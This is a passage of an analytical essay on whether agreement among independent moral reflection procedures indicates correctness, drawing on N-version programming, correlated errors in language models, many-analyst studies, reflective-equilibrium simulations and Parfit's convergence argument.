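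Ron and colleagues nevertheless call their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful. They took majority votes in all 17,296 groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 per program to 130.99 per group, and 11,844 groups (68%) had no failures, a modest improvement on the 56% of single programs that had none. Voting mostly removed rare, severe failures. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times, because a majority can overrule one bad program but not two that share a fault.

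The students' programs were individually less reliable than the agents', but groups of three student programs failed only about a third as often as groups of three agent programs. Voting cut the students' failure rate about 18-fold and the agents' about threefold. The comparison is rough because the populations and reference programs differ, but it suggests that better individual performance does not necessarily make programs better checks on one another.

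### Hard questions and ambiguous ones

In Knight and Leveson's opinion, none of the shared faults came from unclear wording in their specification, which they had carefully rewritten after an earlier project exposed its ambiguities. Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures in 2026 to places where the same specification is particularly hard or ambiguous.

Their evidence better supports the explanation that the problem was hard than that the specification was ambiguous. The most common fault was in two conditions about whether three points fit inside a circle. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that covers them. For the points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), the smallest covering circle has a radius of 1, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of about 5. The specification was clear enough that the smallest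 covering circle was required, and the programmers took a tempting shortcut.

Two other conditions, which involve angles, really were ambiguous. A program can measure the angle inside a corner or outside it. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding makes them give different answers in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson attributed a very similar mistake with cosines in 1986 to the programmers' weak grasp of numerical analysis. So even in software, people can disagree about whether the programmer or the specification is at fault for a discrepancy. In practice, programmers who chose a different reading from the one in the reference program are marked wrong.

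The instruction to find out what people would value after reflection leaves many more questions open than a radar specification does, such as whether "people" includes future generations and how to treat someone who would rather not reflect. In 1986, the experimenters could answer students' questions by email, and they sent the answer to everyone if a question revealed a general flaw in the specification. Whoever commissions a reflection procedure may be unable to answer such questions because they have never considered them.

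Suppose the teams that build A and B interpret the instruction differently, and only one counts future generations. Their procedures may disagree because they have different targets. This is a false alarm, but it is useful if it makes somebody notice the difference in interpretation. If both teams assume without discussion that "people" means those now alive, the procedures may agree and nobody learns that there was a choice.

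Clearer wording would not prevent the other kind of mistake, which is answering an easier question than the one asked. Someone who is asked whether creating a happy life is good in itself may think of happy people they know, notice that these people are glad to be alive, and answer yes. They have then answered a question about people who already exist. A solitary thinker, an assembly and a group of bargaining advocates could all make this substitution, as the programs did with circles.

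### Two studies from July 2026

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that programs can share failures even when their specification is unambiguous. The researchers chose 224 competition problems with precise specifications and a single correct behaviour, then had twelve language models solve them in five programming languages. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. On extreme inputs, such as the largest size allowed, 72% did. The calculation assumes that all tests within each group are equally hard, so some of this excess comes from the varying difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described.

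Individually, 88% of programs passed every test for their problem, and a majority vote among five raised this to 91%. This gain was 44% of what it would have been if the programs' errors were independent, but only 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the prompt made little difference, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. No combination beat the best single model.

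If these findings carry over from code to values, asking one model to play a solitary thinker, an assembly and a group of advocates would give a weaker check than giving those roles to different models. The single model's three transcripts might still look very different. On one programming problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same underlying mistake of using overall figures, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the values in it were arranged. Reviewers who saw only the failure patterns could easily have thought the programs had little in common.

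Almeida and colleagues paired AI-written programs with programs that people had submitted to a competition site before language models were in common use. They counted a pair as failing only when both programs failed on the same input, which is close to counting the errors that comparing their outputs would miss. For three tasks, they measured the improvement in reliability by dividing the average failure rate of single programs by the failure rate of pairs. On one of the tasks, among programs with an average failure rate of 1 in 100,000, this ratio was 212 for two human programs, 119 for two AI programs, and 407 for one of each.

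The mixed pair usually did best, and for some groups of programs on another task it did better than independence would predict. One reason is that different inputs were difficult for people and for models. On that task, about 43% of human-written programs failed on each of 3,725 inputs, compared with only about 2.5% of the programs from commercial models. But a factor of 407 is still far below the 100,000 that independence would give at that failure rate. Almeida and colleagues warn that at such low failure rates a single remaining fault can largely determine the figures.

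This is a reason to have people run at least one of the procedures. B could be a real assembly while an AI simulates the woman in A. It is unclear how much this would help with moral questions, since models learn much of what they can say about ethics from human writing.

### When language models choose the same wrong answer

When two programs are both wrong on the same input, comparing their answers misses the error only if the wrong answers match. Researchers can measure how often this happens by using multiple-choice questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten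 options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

The earlier calculations for A and B assumed random choice among wrong answers. Suppose two procedures are each right 70% of the time on four-option questions and are both wrong only as often as independence predicts. If their answers match a third of the time when both are wrong, as random choice would produce, 94% of their agreements are right. If they match 60% of the time, 90% are right. That share would fall further if the procedures also tended to be wrong on the same questions.

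Using models from different companies only partly prevents shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that models gave more similar wrong answers when they shared a developer or architecture, but also when they were more accurate, even if they shared neither. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) used a measure that adjusts for accuracy and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

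Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. This may not conflict with Kim and colleagues' result, because the two studies measured different things. Nogueira and colleagues tested whether two programs fail on the same tests, while Kim and colleagues tested whether two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Better models could be wrong together less often but agree more closely when they are. Comparing their answers would then miss fewer errors overall but expose a smaller share of their joint errors.

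Kim and colleagues also tested using one model as a judge, with its answers serving as the answer key for other models. The judge underrated models more accurate than itself and overrated less accurate ones, the latter because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A team that scores procedure B by its agreement with procedure A would repeat this error and could not detect it without a real answer key.

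A majority vote does not eliminate shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so all 15 were wrong on only 1.6%. Flagging every question on which any model disagreed would therefore have caught nearly all the majority's errors, but also many questions it got right.

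Some measurements exaggerate how much models have in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models on 568 yes/no questions. But if three forecasters sensibly give an event a 20% chance and it happens, all three have the same large error even though none reasoned badly. Some models may also have seen certain outcomes in training.

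*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim that models agree "too much" needs a baseline for how much independent models would agree, and that this baseline depends on which models and questions the researcher includes. With some choices, the excess agreement almost disappears. For example, a baseline that allows for hard questions will attribute many shared errors to difficulty. This matters for explaining the errors, but it doesn't help reviewers. When A and B agree on a wrong answer, they are equally wrong whether the cause is a hard question or designers who used the same books.

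### Agreement on moral questions

Language models also agree closely about ethics. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), pairs of leading models gave the same moral verdict about 91% of the time. Their verdicts mostly matched the human majority's, although the models and the people often chose different reasons. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between the values that ten models favoured across 3,000 everyday dilemmas. Those correlations are based on scores for ten broad values, so they could hide differences on particular dilemmas.

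The agreement is least reassuring where people disagree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared the models' judgments with the spread of human opinion and found the largest gaps on dilemmas that divided people about evenly. The models also drew on a narrower range of considerations. Their ten most common values made up 82% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35% for people. Autonomy alone made up 22%, compared with less than 6% for people. If several AI-run procedures agreed on the population question, they might all have neglected the same considerations.

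None of these moral studies can show how many of the agreements were errors, because they compare models with human opinion and not with answers known to be correct. Knight and Leveson could find about 19,000 failures among 27 million program runs because they could check each result against the gold program. They acknowledged a very small chance that the gold program shared a fault with all the others, which would mean there were more shared errors than they counted.

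Reviewers could measure how often AI-run procedures share errors in law, mathematics or programming, where answer keys exist. The rate varies with the models and questions even within those subjects, so a low rate on exam questions would be weak evidence that the procedures rarely share errors about population ethics. A high rate would still be a good reason to distrust the procedures' agreement on that subject.

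## How far separate groups diverge when they study the same question

Agreement between A and B is limited evidence that they are right, because they may share errors. Divergence doesn't always mean that one of them made a mistake, since competent groups may study the same question carefully and still reach different answers. If this happens often, reviewers who look for a fault every time A and B differ will often find nothing to fix.

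The closest evidence comes from many-analyst studies, in which scientists give several teams the same data and the same question. Analysing data is more like reflection than writing a program to a precise specification is, because it takes more judgment. Teams have to decide, for instance, which cases to leave out and which other influences to allow for.

### Red cards and brain scans

In *Many analysts, one data set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect (one unlikely to appear by chance if skin tone made no difference), and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (11% lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), with a median of 1.31.

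If we pick two of the 29 teams at random, there is a 44% chance that only one of them found a significant effect. Silberzahn and colleagues found that the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs, and peer ratings of their analyses did not explain the spread. They concluded that even experts with honest intentions may find it difficult to avoid such variation when the data are complex.

Counting verdicts can make teams look further apart than they are. Two teams with odds ratios of 1.28 and 1.34 may fall on opposite sides of the threshold for significance. *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer et al., 2020) draws on intermediate results as well as verdicts, so it could examine this directly. Seventy teams received brain scans of 108 people who had made risky decisions, and had up to 100 days to answer yes or no to each of nine hypotheses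 about activity in particular brain regions.

On one hypothesis, 84% of teams answered yes, and on three others only 6% did. On the remaining five, between 21% and 37% answered yes. Two teams chosen at random would have disagreed on about 30% of the hypotheses. Yet most teams had produced similar maps of brain activity before they applied a threshold, and even teams with very similar maps gave different answers. The answers varied about as much even when the researchers applied the same threshold and the same definition of each brain region to every map.

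Some of the spread had identifiable causes. Teams with smoother maps, which blur together activity at neighbouring points, were more likely to answer yes. The choice of software and the method of correcting for many simultaneous tests may also have mattered, but the evidence was less consistent. Each of these three factors explained at most a small part of the variation.

The researchers also found mistakes. For two hypotheses, seven teams' maps were roughly the reverse of everyone else's. Four of these teams had failed to separate the brain's response to larger gains from its general response to the task, and two had included overlapping variables that changed the meaning of their result. The seventh team's description lacked the details needed to identify the cause. On the first of these hypotheses, most of the seven teams still answered no, as the majority did, so comparing verdicts alone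 would not have exposed them. This is a strong reason for reflection procedures to report their reasoning and intermediate results as well as a final yes or no.

The majority was not necessarily right either. When the researchers pooled the teams' maps, they found support for four hypotheses, including three on which most teams had answered no. This suggests that reviewers should not assume the dissenters made the mistake, although the pooled analysis could also be wrong.

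Experts also predicted the verdicts poorly. Before the results came out, researchers in the field traded in prediction markets on the share of teams that would answer yes to each hypothesis. On average, traders who had analysed the data predicted 60% and outsiders predicted 69%, while the actual average was about 28%. The designers of A and B may be just as bad at guessing how often sound versions of their procedures would disagree.

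### Mistakes and ordinary choices

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) tried to find out why research teams' results differ. They gave 73 teams survey data from 31 countries and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Every team that finished would become a co-author whatever it found, so nobody needed a striking result to get published. Some teams drew separate conclusions about the number of immigrants and the rate of arrival, for a total of 89 conclusions. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and judged that the data could not test it in 12.

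Breznau and colleagues recorded 166 features of the teams and their analyses, including the choice of variables and the statistical method. The 107 features shared by at least three teams explained only about 5% of the variation in the numerical estimates and 20% of the variation in the conclusions. Neither expertise nor prior attitudes to immigration made a detectable difference. The researchers attributed most of the spread to many small decisions that analysts hardly notice they are making.

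The 95% figure probably overstates how mysterious the causes are. As a benchmark, the researchers simulated 2,304 possible analyses by varying the decisions themselves, and 23 decisions still explained only about 16% of the variation. The effect of one choice may depend on several others, in which case a statistical model that mostly considers choices one at a time will miss much of their influence. Someone comparing the design records of A and B may have the same problem, because the records may contain every choice that led to the divergence without showing which combination was responsible.

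The sociologist Per Engzell raised a different objection in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (2023), pointing out that the study had tested several hypotheses instead of one. Teams could choose between different measures of immigration and six measures of support for policies on subjects as different as housing and unemployment. Immigration might reduce support for unemployment benefits without affecting support for pensions, in which case two teams could reach different conclusions and both be right. In *Reply to Engzell* (2023), Breznau and Rinke agreed that careful specification matters, but said they had wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

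Both positions are reasonable, and Engzell's matters more for reflection procedures. "Does immigration reduce support for social policy?" means different things depending on the measure chosen, and "Is creating additional happy lives good in itself?" may be no more precise. Some of the teams' disagreement therefore arose because they were answering different questions. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, likewise argue that avoidable pitfalls contributed to the spread in studies of this type, so the figures from those studies may overstate how much disagreement is inevitable.

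Breznau and colleagues also checked every team's code. Some teams changed their results or conclusions after learning that their code contained a mistake or did not match the analysis they had intended. All the teams could also revise their work after seeing the other teams' conflicting results, but none did.

A companion experiment shows how much of the spread disappears when the task leaves little room for judgment. In *The reliability of replications*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025) asked 85 teams to reproduce numbers from a published article on immigration and social policy. This time the teams' results could be checked against the original figures. The experimenters gave 39 teams the article and its code, and gave the other 46 only a description of the methods and a verbal summary of the results.

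| | Teams with the original code | Teams with a description only |
|---|---|---|
| Results with the same direction and significance as the original | 95.7% | 89.3% |
| The same, after correction of obvious mistakes | 98.2% | 92.3% |
| Results within 1% of the original number | 76.9% | 48.1% |

If a team with the code gets the direction and significance right 95.7% of the time, two such teams can disagree about them on at most about 9% of results. For teams with only a description, the limit is about 21%. Both limits are well below the 44% in the red-card study, where teams designed their own analyses. So a complete specification removes much of the divergence but not all of it, even on a supposedly mechanical task.

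The experimenters read the teams' code to find out why results differed from the original. They found 29 plain mistakes, such as copying a line of code without changing the variable name or entering 1996 instead of 2006, and 62 cases in which a team had followed its own usual practice. For example, some teams counted people who help in a family business as unemployed or outside the labour force, whereas the original article counted them as part-time workers. The choice of software also affected results, because one program always rounds a final 5 up and another sometimes rounds it down.

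In another 22 cases, the experimenters could not tell whether a team had made a mistake or followed its usual practice, even though they could see the code and knew the correct result. Reviewers of a reflection procedure would have far less information. The experimenters corrected only 14 mistakes, because for many of the others they did not know what the team would have done instead. One team had compared each country with Australia, noting that the original authors did not say which country they had used. The original authors' code showed that they had used the United States, but the experimenters left the team's choice alone because the team had not seen it as a mistake.

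### One hundred published claims

Researchers may choose questions for many-analyst studies because the questions are controversial, so the results may not be typical. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by drawing a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. At least five analysts separately tested one claim from each study, using the original data.

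When Aczel and colleagues compared effect sizes, only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original in Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between groups as a fraction of the ordinary variation between individuals. The figure rose to 57% with a margin four times as wide, according to *Same Data, Divergent Results* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a research blog's summary of the project. Conclusions agreed more often than effect sizes, with 74% of reanalyses supporting the original claim, nearly a quarter inconclusive, and only 2% finding an effect in the opposite direction.

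The low rate of direct contradiction matters because an analyst who finds no clear effect has not shown that the original claim is false. Similarly, B's assembly might answer "no" because most members think extra lives have no value in themselves, or because most are not convinced that they do. In the second case, B's "no" conflicts much less with A's "yes". If procedures could return "undecided", reviewers could distinguish a contradiction from a difference in how much evidence each procedure requires.

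The more analysts look at a claim, the more likely it is that one of them will disagree. The Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, one of whose researchers took part, reports in *In social science research, the same data often leads to different conclusions* that all the analysts supported the original conclusion in only 34% of the studies. A procedure that flagged a study whenever any reanalysis departed from the original conclusion would therefore have flagged about two-thirds of them. If every claim had the same 74% chance of being supported by each reanalysis, all five reanalyses would have supported it only 22% of the time. The observed 34% is higher, which suggests that some claims hold up under almost any reasonable analysis while others depend heavily on the analyst.

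The average effect fell from 0.73 in the original studies to 0.49 in the reanalyses, which suggests that some of the original authors, or the journals that selected their papers, had favoured analyses with impressive results. If reasonable choices were the only cause of the divergence, one would expect the reanalyses to find larger effects about as often as smaller ones. For the same reason, a consistent difference between two groups of procedures may be more informative than a single divergence. If assemblies built by ten teams all gave extra lives less weight than ten simulated individuals did, reviewers could rule out one team's odd choices as the explanation.

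### Small assemblies

Procedure B resembles a citizens' jury, in which a few dozen randomly chosen residents hear evidence, deliberate for some days and make a recommendation. Unlike the teams in many-analyst studies, juries differ in their members' values as well as their methods, and they are small enough that who happens to be selected matters.

Random selection alone can make sound assemblies disagree, as the example of 501 people showed, and small ones can disagree even when the public is not closely divided. If 60% of the public would answer yes after good deliberation, two juries of 25 whose members simply voted their considered views would disagree 26% of the time, compared with about 1% for two assemblies of 151. So the two juries could disagree almost as often as two brain-imaging teams even if their deliberations had no effect on the outcome.

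Deliberation could increase this figure if one persuasive juror swayed a whole jury, because that juror's influence would not cancel out as 25 separate opinions do. It could reduce the figure if good evidence moved most people the same way. If the evidence raised support from 60% to 75%, two juries of 25 would rarely disagree.

Organizers who wanted to use juries to check each other would need more than one jury of each kind. Several juries with the same briefing and rules would show how much recommendations vary because of who is selected and how the discussion goes. Other juries with a different briefing would show how much variation the briefing adds. With only one jury of each kind, nobody could separate these causes. Every jury would also need to answer the same specific question, because two lists of recommendations in the jurors' own words can easily share general aims but conflict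 in the details.

### Simulations of reflective equilibrium

Teams in many-analyst studies investigate facts about the world. Computer models of reflective equilibrium are closer to what procedure A is supposed to do, because they simulate a person fitting principles and judgments together.

Beisbart, Betz and Brun published one such model in 2021. An agent starts with a fixed pool of sentences, the logical relations between them, and initial commitments to some of the sentences. The agent then repeats two steps:

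1. Holding the commitments fixed, choose the theory with the best balance of account (how well it fits the commitments) and systematicity (how much it explains with few principles).
2. Holding the theory fixed, choose the commitments with the best balance of account and faithfulness (how close they stay to the initial commitments).

The process ends when neither step changes anything. Suppose the woman in procedure A believes that happiness is always good and that nobody has a reason to create a happy child for the child's own sake. A theory on which more happiness always makes the world better conflicts with the second belief. She may keep that belief and accept an imperfect fit if faithfulness has a high weight, or give it up and answer yes to the population question if the weight is low. The model requires these weights, but it is hard to say what would make one set correct.

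"Convergence" here means that a single agent reaches a stable position, which may differ from the positions other agents reach. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) uses another model to study whether different agents reach the same position. The agents encounter cases one at a time, much as philosophers encounter thought experiments. A case is a string of yes/no features. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, the proportion of features on which another case may differ from it and still count as acceptable. Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them.

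When the rule and the intuition agree, the agent sorts the case. When they conflict, the agent can suppress the intuition, move the central case, change the tolerance, or postpone the decision. To guarantee that every agent finishes, agents cannot reverse earlier judgments and must follow the rule when they meet a postponed case again. An individual agent has converged when the rule sorts all the cases correctly. Two agents have converged with each other only if they end up with the same rule and the same sorted lists.

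A small example shows how they can diverge. Suppose four features matter to whether creating a child is good: the parents planned it, the community has room, the child will be happy, and nobody else will suffer. Two copies of the woman start with the same central case, which has all four features (YYYY), and the same rule, which accepts any case that differs from the central case in at most one feature. The first case they meet is NNYY, an unplanned child in a crowded community who will be happy and harm no one. Both have the intuition that creating this child is good, but the case differs from their central case in two features.

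One copy moves her central case to NYYY and the other moves hers to YNYY. Each change is the smallest that brings NNYY within the rule. Next they consider an unplanned child in a community with plenty of room, coded NYYY. The first copy accepts this case and the second rejects it, although both started from the same point, had the same intuition, considered the cases in the same order and followed the rules of the method.

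In the simulations, such choices accumulated, and ten agents who started with different rules usually ended in nearly ten different equilibria. Agents who started with the same rule diverged much less, but they did not always agree, even when they also shared intuitions and the order of cases. More intuitions generally led to more divergence, because each conflict between a rule and an intuition gave the agents another chance to choose differently. Agents came close to full agreement only under conditions that Baumgaertner and Lassiter consider implausible for real people, such as sharing a starting rule, a ranking of features, a habitual way of resolving conflicts and the order of cases.

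Agents also agreed more when the intuitions followed a pattern, with all the intuitively acceptable cases sharing a certain feature. This advantage disappeared once more than about a tenth of cases came with intuitions. Agents who mostly adjusted their tolerance agreed more than those who moved their central case, but their agreement was sometimes worthless, because after a run of cases that seemed intuitively wrong they could lower their tolerance so far that they accepted nothing.

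Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that their assumptions make reflection easier than it really is, so real people should find it even harder to agree. This is convincing for some assumptions, such as having each agent balance a set of cases against one rule instead of many. It is less convincing for the ban on reversing earlier judgments, which ensures that each agent finishes but also preserves the effects of an arbitrary early choice that a real person might reconsider. The agents also never talk to one another, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that the agents would converge much faster if they did. Reflection procedures used to check each other have to give up this faster convergence, because agreement is weaker evidence if the procedures exchanged arguments along the way.

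Two agents would also disagree about a given question less often than the number of equilibria suggests. With five features there are 128 possible equilibria, apart from accepting everything or rejecting everything, so two agents who chose at random would match less than 1% of the time. But different equilibria can agree on many cases. The two copies of the woman have different final rules if they change nothing else, yet those rules agree on 10 of the 16 possible cases. Reviewers who asked only about one of those ten would see no divergence.

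### How often an alarm would sound

The many-analyst studies show roughly how often competent groups reach different verdicts. In the table below, the middle column shows how often two randomly chosen verdicts differ, and the last column shows how often three are not unanimous. On a yes/no question, the last figure is always 1.5 times the middle one, because two of the three pairs differ whenever three verdicts are not unanimous.

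| Study | Two verdicts differ | Three verdicts are not unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Silberzahn and colleagues, red cards | 44% | 67% |
| Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, average of nine hypotheses | 30% | 44% |
| Breznau and colleagues (2022), leaving out "not testable" | 42% | 64% |

In Aczel and colleagues' broader sample, a lower share of reanalyses, 26%, failed to support the original conclusion. It therefore seems reasonable to expect two competent groups to give different yes/no verdicts between a quarter and a half of the time on questions that leave room for judgment. An alarm that sounded whenever A, B and C differed at all might sound on about half of all questions, or more.

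These percentages include some groups that made mistakes, so they overstate how often faultless work diverges. But the studies that looked for mistakes found that ordinary choices caused divergence more often than mistakes did. Reflection procedures would probably diverge more often than teams of analysts, because analysts share a dataset and training in statistics. The procedures would diverge less on easy moral questions, but the population question is not easy.

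How much an alarm should worry reviewers depends on how often sound procedures diverge. Suppose reviewers think there is a 40% chance that A or B has a serious fault, and that a faulty pair would diverge 60% of the time. If sound procedures never diverged, an alarm would prove a fault. If they diverge 30% of the time, the alarm sounds on 42% of questions and raises the probability of a fault from 40% to 57%. If they diverge 45% of the time, the probability rises to 47%, which is hardly enough to justify an investigation.

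Reviewers could measure the ordinary variation between teams by having two teams build A separately from the same specification, and two others build B. If the two versions of A disagree with each other about as often as they disagree with B, a difference between A and B is weak evidence about either design. If versions of the same design nearly always agree but A and B often differ, something in the two designs is responsible, though it might be a difference in target or a legitimate choice of method rather than an error.

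## Which flaws comparison can expose and which it misses

Comparison can expose a flaw only if the flaw affects the procedures differently. If two teams each build procedure A and two others each build procedure B, reviewers can learn whether a divergence comes from the designs. But comparing the four versions will not reveal a defect that gives them all the same wrong answer.

A programming mistake in A may go unnoticed if B and C run on the same software. It may also spoil A's reasoning without changing its answer. Comparing answers would then miss the mistake, even though it could make A's next answer wrong.

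A defect shared by every procedure can still cause a divergence if the designs react to it differently. Suppose nobody in A or B can picture a billion lives. The woman in A might ignore numbers and answer no, while B's assembly might fall back on the rule that more is better and vote yes. Two unrelated defects can also hide each other. If a persuasive speaker wrongly wins B over to yes, and a clerk records A's no as a yes, the two records match.

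### Ten flaws, one at a time

Each row of this table describes a case where the three procedures would have returned the same correct answer without the flaw, and where the flaw changes at least one of their answers.

| Flaw | What the procedures share | Likely result | Variation that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk reverses C's answer when recording it | Nothing relevant | Divergence | Record the result again |
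| A gifted speaker sways B's assembly | Nothing relevant | Divergence | Draw a second assembly |
| A stops before the woman hears the main objections | Nothing relevant | Divergence | Let A continue |
| A hears the case for larger populations first, and B hears it last | The arguments, but not their order | Divergence | Reverse the order in each |
| All three briefings describe a faulty experiment | A false belief | Agreement | Leave the experiment out of one briefing |
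| Every design leaves out the same group of people | A gap in who takes part | Agreement | Add the group to one assembly |
| Nobody involved has a feeling for very large numbers | A bias common to human minds | Usually agreement | Add a reasoner without the bias |
| The question allows only yes or no, but the right answer depends on how many people already exist | The wording | Usually agreement | Let one procedure answer in its own words |
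| Every procedure stops once opinions have held steady for ten years | The stopping rule | Agreement | Let one run for another century |
| One idea converts everyone who studies for long enough | Exposure to the idea | Agreement in the end | Compare the procedures at earlier stages |

Comparison is good at exposing accidents and influences that reach only one procedure. It loses this advantage if the influence spreads, as it would if the gifted speaker had also written the briefing that A and C use. However, a divergence caused by the order of arguments may be a false alarm.

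A single false belief can lead very different procedures to the same error. Suppose a famous but faulty study concludes that people deny the value of extra lives only because they cannot imagine large numbers. The woman, the assembly and the advocates all accept this as settled psychology and discount the intuition behind "no". All three therefore answer yes, and their records show different reasoning that looks sensible.

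Slavery is a historical example of an error that comparison would have missed. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer notes that many societies accepted slavery and that their moral authorities often endorsed it. Aristotle treated the capture of slaves as a legitimate kind of hunting or war, and the book of Exodus tells owners how severely they may beat a slave. These societies had different religions and forms of government, so comparing their moral teachings would have revealed plenty of disagreement, but much less about slavery. In all of them, slaves had little say in what the authorities taught. Comparing an assembly that included slaves with one that did not might have exposed the error, but someone would first have had to think of including them.

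Every variation in the last column takes little effort to try once somebody suspects the flaw, but the flaw makes the procedures agree, so nobody has a reason to suspect it.

### An idea that captures every procedure

Comparison would miss the most extreme error if a single idea captured every version of a person on the way to full information, as Carlsmith feared might happen to him. Acquiring full information means encountering every idea, including any that would change a person's values in ways their present self would hate.

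Carlsmith credits Carl Shulman with a less exotic version of the problem, which involves machines that produce bliss. People who regularly spend time in them come to believe that such time is the highest good, because their brains receive so strong a reward. If full information includes this experience, the woman in A, the members of B and the advocates in C will all enter the machines and come out wanting more. They will agree, their views will be stable, and they will attribute their earlier doubts to ignorance. Reviewers would see the same results if bliss really were the highest good.

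One possible test is to distrust any influence that would have worked regardless of its content, such as a speaker who can convince people of anything. Carlsmith thinks this catches too little, since some dangerous ideas may work only because of their content. It may also catch too much, because people grow attached to whichever town they were raised in, and few would call that brainwashing.

Comparing the procedures at intervals gives reviewers a better chance of detecting the error. Suppose the idea has a 5% chance each century of capturing each procedure it has not yet captured, independently of the other two. After 20 centuries, there is a 69% chance that it has captured some but not all of them, so their answers differ. After 100 centuries, there is a 98% chance that it has captured all three, so reviewers who see only the final answers will probably find agreement. Those who compare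 answers every century will almost certainly see them change at different times.

Reviewers would see the same pattern if the procedures were discovering a difficult truth one after another, so they would need to study what caused each change. For example, they could give a written summary of the reasons for the idea to a procedure that has not been exposed to it. If the summary is convincing, the idea has some support apart from its effect on those exposed to it. If only direct exposure is convincing, reviewers have grounds for suspicion but no proof, because some experiences may be impossible to understand from a description.

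Designers could also give one procedure much less than full information. Carlsmith says he trusts his imagined ghost more when it is alone, not much cleverer than he is, and unable to alter its own mind. A limited procedure like this might disagree with the others because it had escaped capture, or because they had learned something it could not.

Carlsmith is not sure that such an idea could exist. If well-informed minds can value anything at all, as followers of David Hume believe, it would be surprising if one idea persuaded all of them. It would be less surprising if an idea persuaded most people who reflect in the ways designers happen to favour.

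### Parfit's mountain

When A, B and C agree, reviewers who trust the answer are inferring truth from agreement. Derek Parfit made a similar inference about moral theories in *On What Matters* (2011). He argued that the best versions of three rival theories agree about which acts are wrong:

- Kantianism tells people to follow principles that everyone could rationally will to be universal laws.
- Rule consequentialism tells them to follow the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best.
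- Contractualism, in T. M. Scanlon's version, tells them to follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

Parfit's argument begins with the Kantian test of which principles everyone could rationally will. He thought everyone has strong reasons to want the impartially best outcome, and that in this choice nobody's reasons to favour themselves or their families outweigh those. So the principles that pass the test are those that would make things go best, as rule consequentialists recommend. He then argued that these are also the only principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A review of the book, *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2*, quotes his summary: "These people are climbing the mountain on different sides." McNaughton and Rawling write in *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles* that he took this convergence as encouraging evidence that he was on the right track.

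The inference has some force because the theories start from different ideas: one from outcomes, another from what a rational person could will, and the third from what people can justify to each other. Philosophers in each tradition have spent generations looking for mistakes in the other two. If all three theories were badly wrong, it would be surprising for their errors to lead to the same principles.

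But Parfit chose and revised the versions he compared. He wanted the best form of each theory and was willing to depart from what Kant believed. The agreement he found is therefore weaker evidence than if three separate groups had improved the theories without knowing where the others were heading. It also depends on his claim about impartial reasons. Someone who thinks that a parent's reasons to protect a child can outweigh the impartial good has no grounds to accept that the Kantian and consequentialist principles match.

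*On What Matters* may also compare the wrong version of consequentialism. *Climb every mountain?* argues that Parfit misunderstood how a plausible rule consequentialism should deal with the number of people who accept a moral code. A rule might work very well if everybody accepts it but badly if a tenth of people do not. The paper proposes a "variable-rate" theory, which it says keeps Parfit's main insight but avoids a fatal objection to his formulation.

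Even if the three theories agree about which acts are wrong, they disagree about why. A consequentialist appeals to results and a contractualist to what people could reasonably reject. If there is only one correct explanation, at least two of the theories are mistaken, and nobody could discover this by comparing their verdicts. Comparing only the verdicts of A, B and C would miss the same kind of error. If A returns yes because happiness is good wherever it occurs, and B returns yes because humanity has a duty to continue, reviewers should treat the conflict between those reasons as a sign of error.

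### Truth or a common cause

People may also agree because the same evolutionary history, culture or pressure to conform has shaped their beliefs. Chappell's *Knowing What Matters* sets out a related objection to moral realism from Sharon Street. Natural causes shape people's moral intuitions, but moral facts, as many realists understand them, cause nothing. Many different moral outlooks are also internally coherent, so it would be a "striking coincidence" if those natural causes had led people to the one true morality. Agreement among people with the same evolutionary past would not make the coincidence any less striking.

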